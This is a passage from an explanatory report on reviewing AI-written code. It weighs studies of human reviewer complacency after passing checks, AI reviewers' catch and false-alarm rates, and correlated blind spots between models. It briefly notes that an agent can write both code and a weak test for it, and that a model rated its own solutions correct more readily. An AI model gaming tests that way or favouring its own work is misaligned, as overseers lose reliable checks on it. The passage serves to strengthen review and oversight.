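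Whether human review has become a formality is harder to establish. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, which suggests that many people only skim the code at that stage. All but one had at some time accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but most developers could probably say the same about code from colleagues, so we can conclude little about AI from this result.

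### Whether a passing check makes reviewers less careful

The most direct experiment would show people the same change with and without a green check and count the faults they find, but the closest recent studies vary something other than the check.

Jain and colleagues' experiment is probably the most relevant, because an AI label of "accurate" resembles a green check. People relied too much on these labels, even though the AI was often wrong about the sentences in the experiment. But the participants were online workers judging facts, and a programmer may treat a test result differently from an AI's opinion.

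*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines six large software projects that adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's checks automatically. After adoption, reviewers' comments on test code fell sharply, to a median of zero for changes that involved tests. Comments that pointed out defects or suggested better tests also became less common.

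One explanation is that reviewers saw the tests pass and stopped reading them. Automation may also have handled small problems that people used to mention, and a reviewer can read code without commenting. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. If reviewers do read passing tests less carefully, this is a particular concern with agents, because an agent can write both the code and a weak test for it.

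Surveys suggest that passing automated checks isn't always enough for reviewers to accept AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said how willing they were to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. For all eight kinds of change in the survey, they were less willing when an AI had written it. Their answers may differ from what they approve in practice, for example when they are tired.

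Being told who wrote the code can also affect a reviewer's choice. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 students and 14 professionals pairs of repairs for security flaws. Participants knew that both repairs had passed the relevant tests. After they chose one, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one repair and an AI the other. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human repair. Because every repair had passed, the study can't show how passing tests affects how carefully people review a repair.

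Research in other fields fills some of the gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes its evidence on time pressure from pathology and on fading skills from a 1983 paper about industrial automation. *Waypoint* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, but sources could help them judge when to trust it.

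Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide for themselves first. This is hard to arrange when reviewers receive only work that has passed the validators, because they already know the result. A team can instead list what each validator did not examine, as the first table in the account of the cycling report does.

The team should also measure how much its reviewers catch, because the 70% in the arithmetic is only an assumption. It can mix known-bad deliverables into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. It can also include known-good ones to see how often reviewers reject acceptable work. In METR's study, maintainers re-accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had already merged.

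### Model reviewers and the errors they share

To replace human reviewers, agents have to find the defects that the validators missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. A human reviewer had found the bug before the merge in about half of the changes, and somebody found it afterwards in the rest.

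The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its first five findings for 71.9% of the changes, at about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so for 47.7%. Yang and colleagues calculate that human and AI reviewers together would catch 82.1%. They add the half that people found before the merge to the 64.2% of the other half that the AI found. The 50% for human reviewers results from how the researchers chose the changes, so it doesn't fairly measure people's ability.

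AI reviewers did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code collections at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. People were relatively better at finding maintenance problems and relatively worse at finding severe bugs. A team can reasonably use these patterns to choose the fifth that people should read.

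The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, and finding a known bug in a list of comments is easier than deciding whether to accept a change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested that decision on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework, that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Stronger tests and a check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

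| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong changes, and across all settings the models rejected about 9% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If Opus at high effort screened those changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones, the share of accepted changes that are wrong would fall from 17% to about 9%, a useful but partial improvement.

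The labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the failing test may check something the issue never required. Without those changes, the study no longer shows that higher effort helps. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which develops a system that uses this kind of review.

Model reviewers may also miss faults because they share the blind spots of the model that wrote the work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of defects will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they always miss the same defects, in which case the second review adds nothing.

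Real models fall between those extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. So more accurate models aren't necessarily better checks on each other. In a test in *Coding Triangle* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to judge its own solutions correct than another model's.

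In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another developer was no better than the original model. Some of the records lack the models' original output, and Song excluded one set because its origin was uncertain.

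Asking a model to be stricter can lead it to raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models find faults in correct code. Yang and colleagues found that prompting for a more thorough search raised the share of bugs found by up to 5.8%, but their benchmark would not have shown an increase in false alarms.

These results support adding agents to human review more than replacing human reviewers with agents. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 820 deliverables from the earlier example and catches half of the 120 defective ones. People then read a selected fifth of the rest, which contains 60% of the 60 remaining defective deliverables, and catch 70% of those. About 35 defective deliverables are left, nearly the same as when people read everything. The AI reviewer would also reject about 63 sound deliverables at the 9% rate, and someone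 would have to deal with those. If people tended to miss the same defects as the AI and caught only 35%, about 47 defective deliverables would be left.

This arrangement is close to what Monperrus proposes, since people no longer read every routine change. The two differ mainly on work that an agent approves with confidence. Monperrus would have people step in when the agent reports uncertainty or the change is risky, but more than half of the errors in Jain and colleagues' experiment came with high confidence. A random audit of 100 confident approvals would give a team its own estimate of how many are wrong, and if that number stayed low, the team could reasonably reduce human review.
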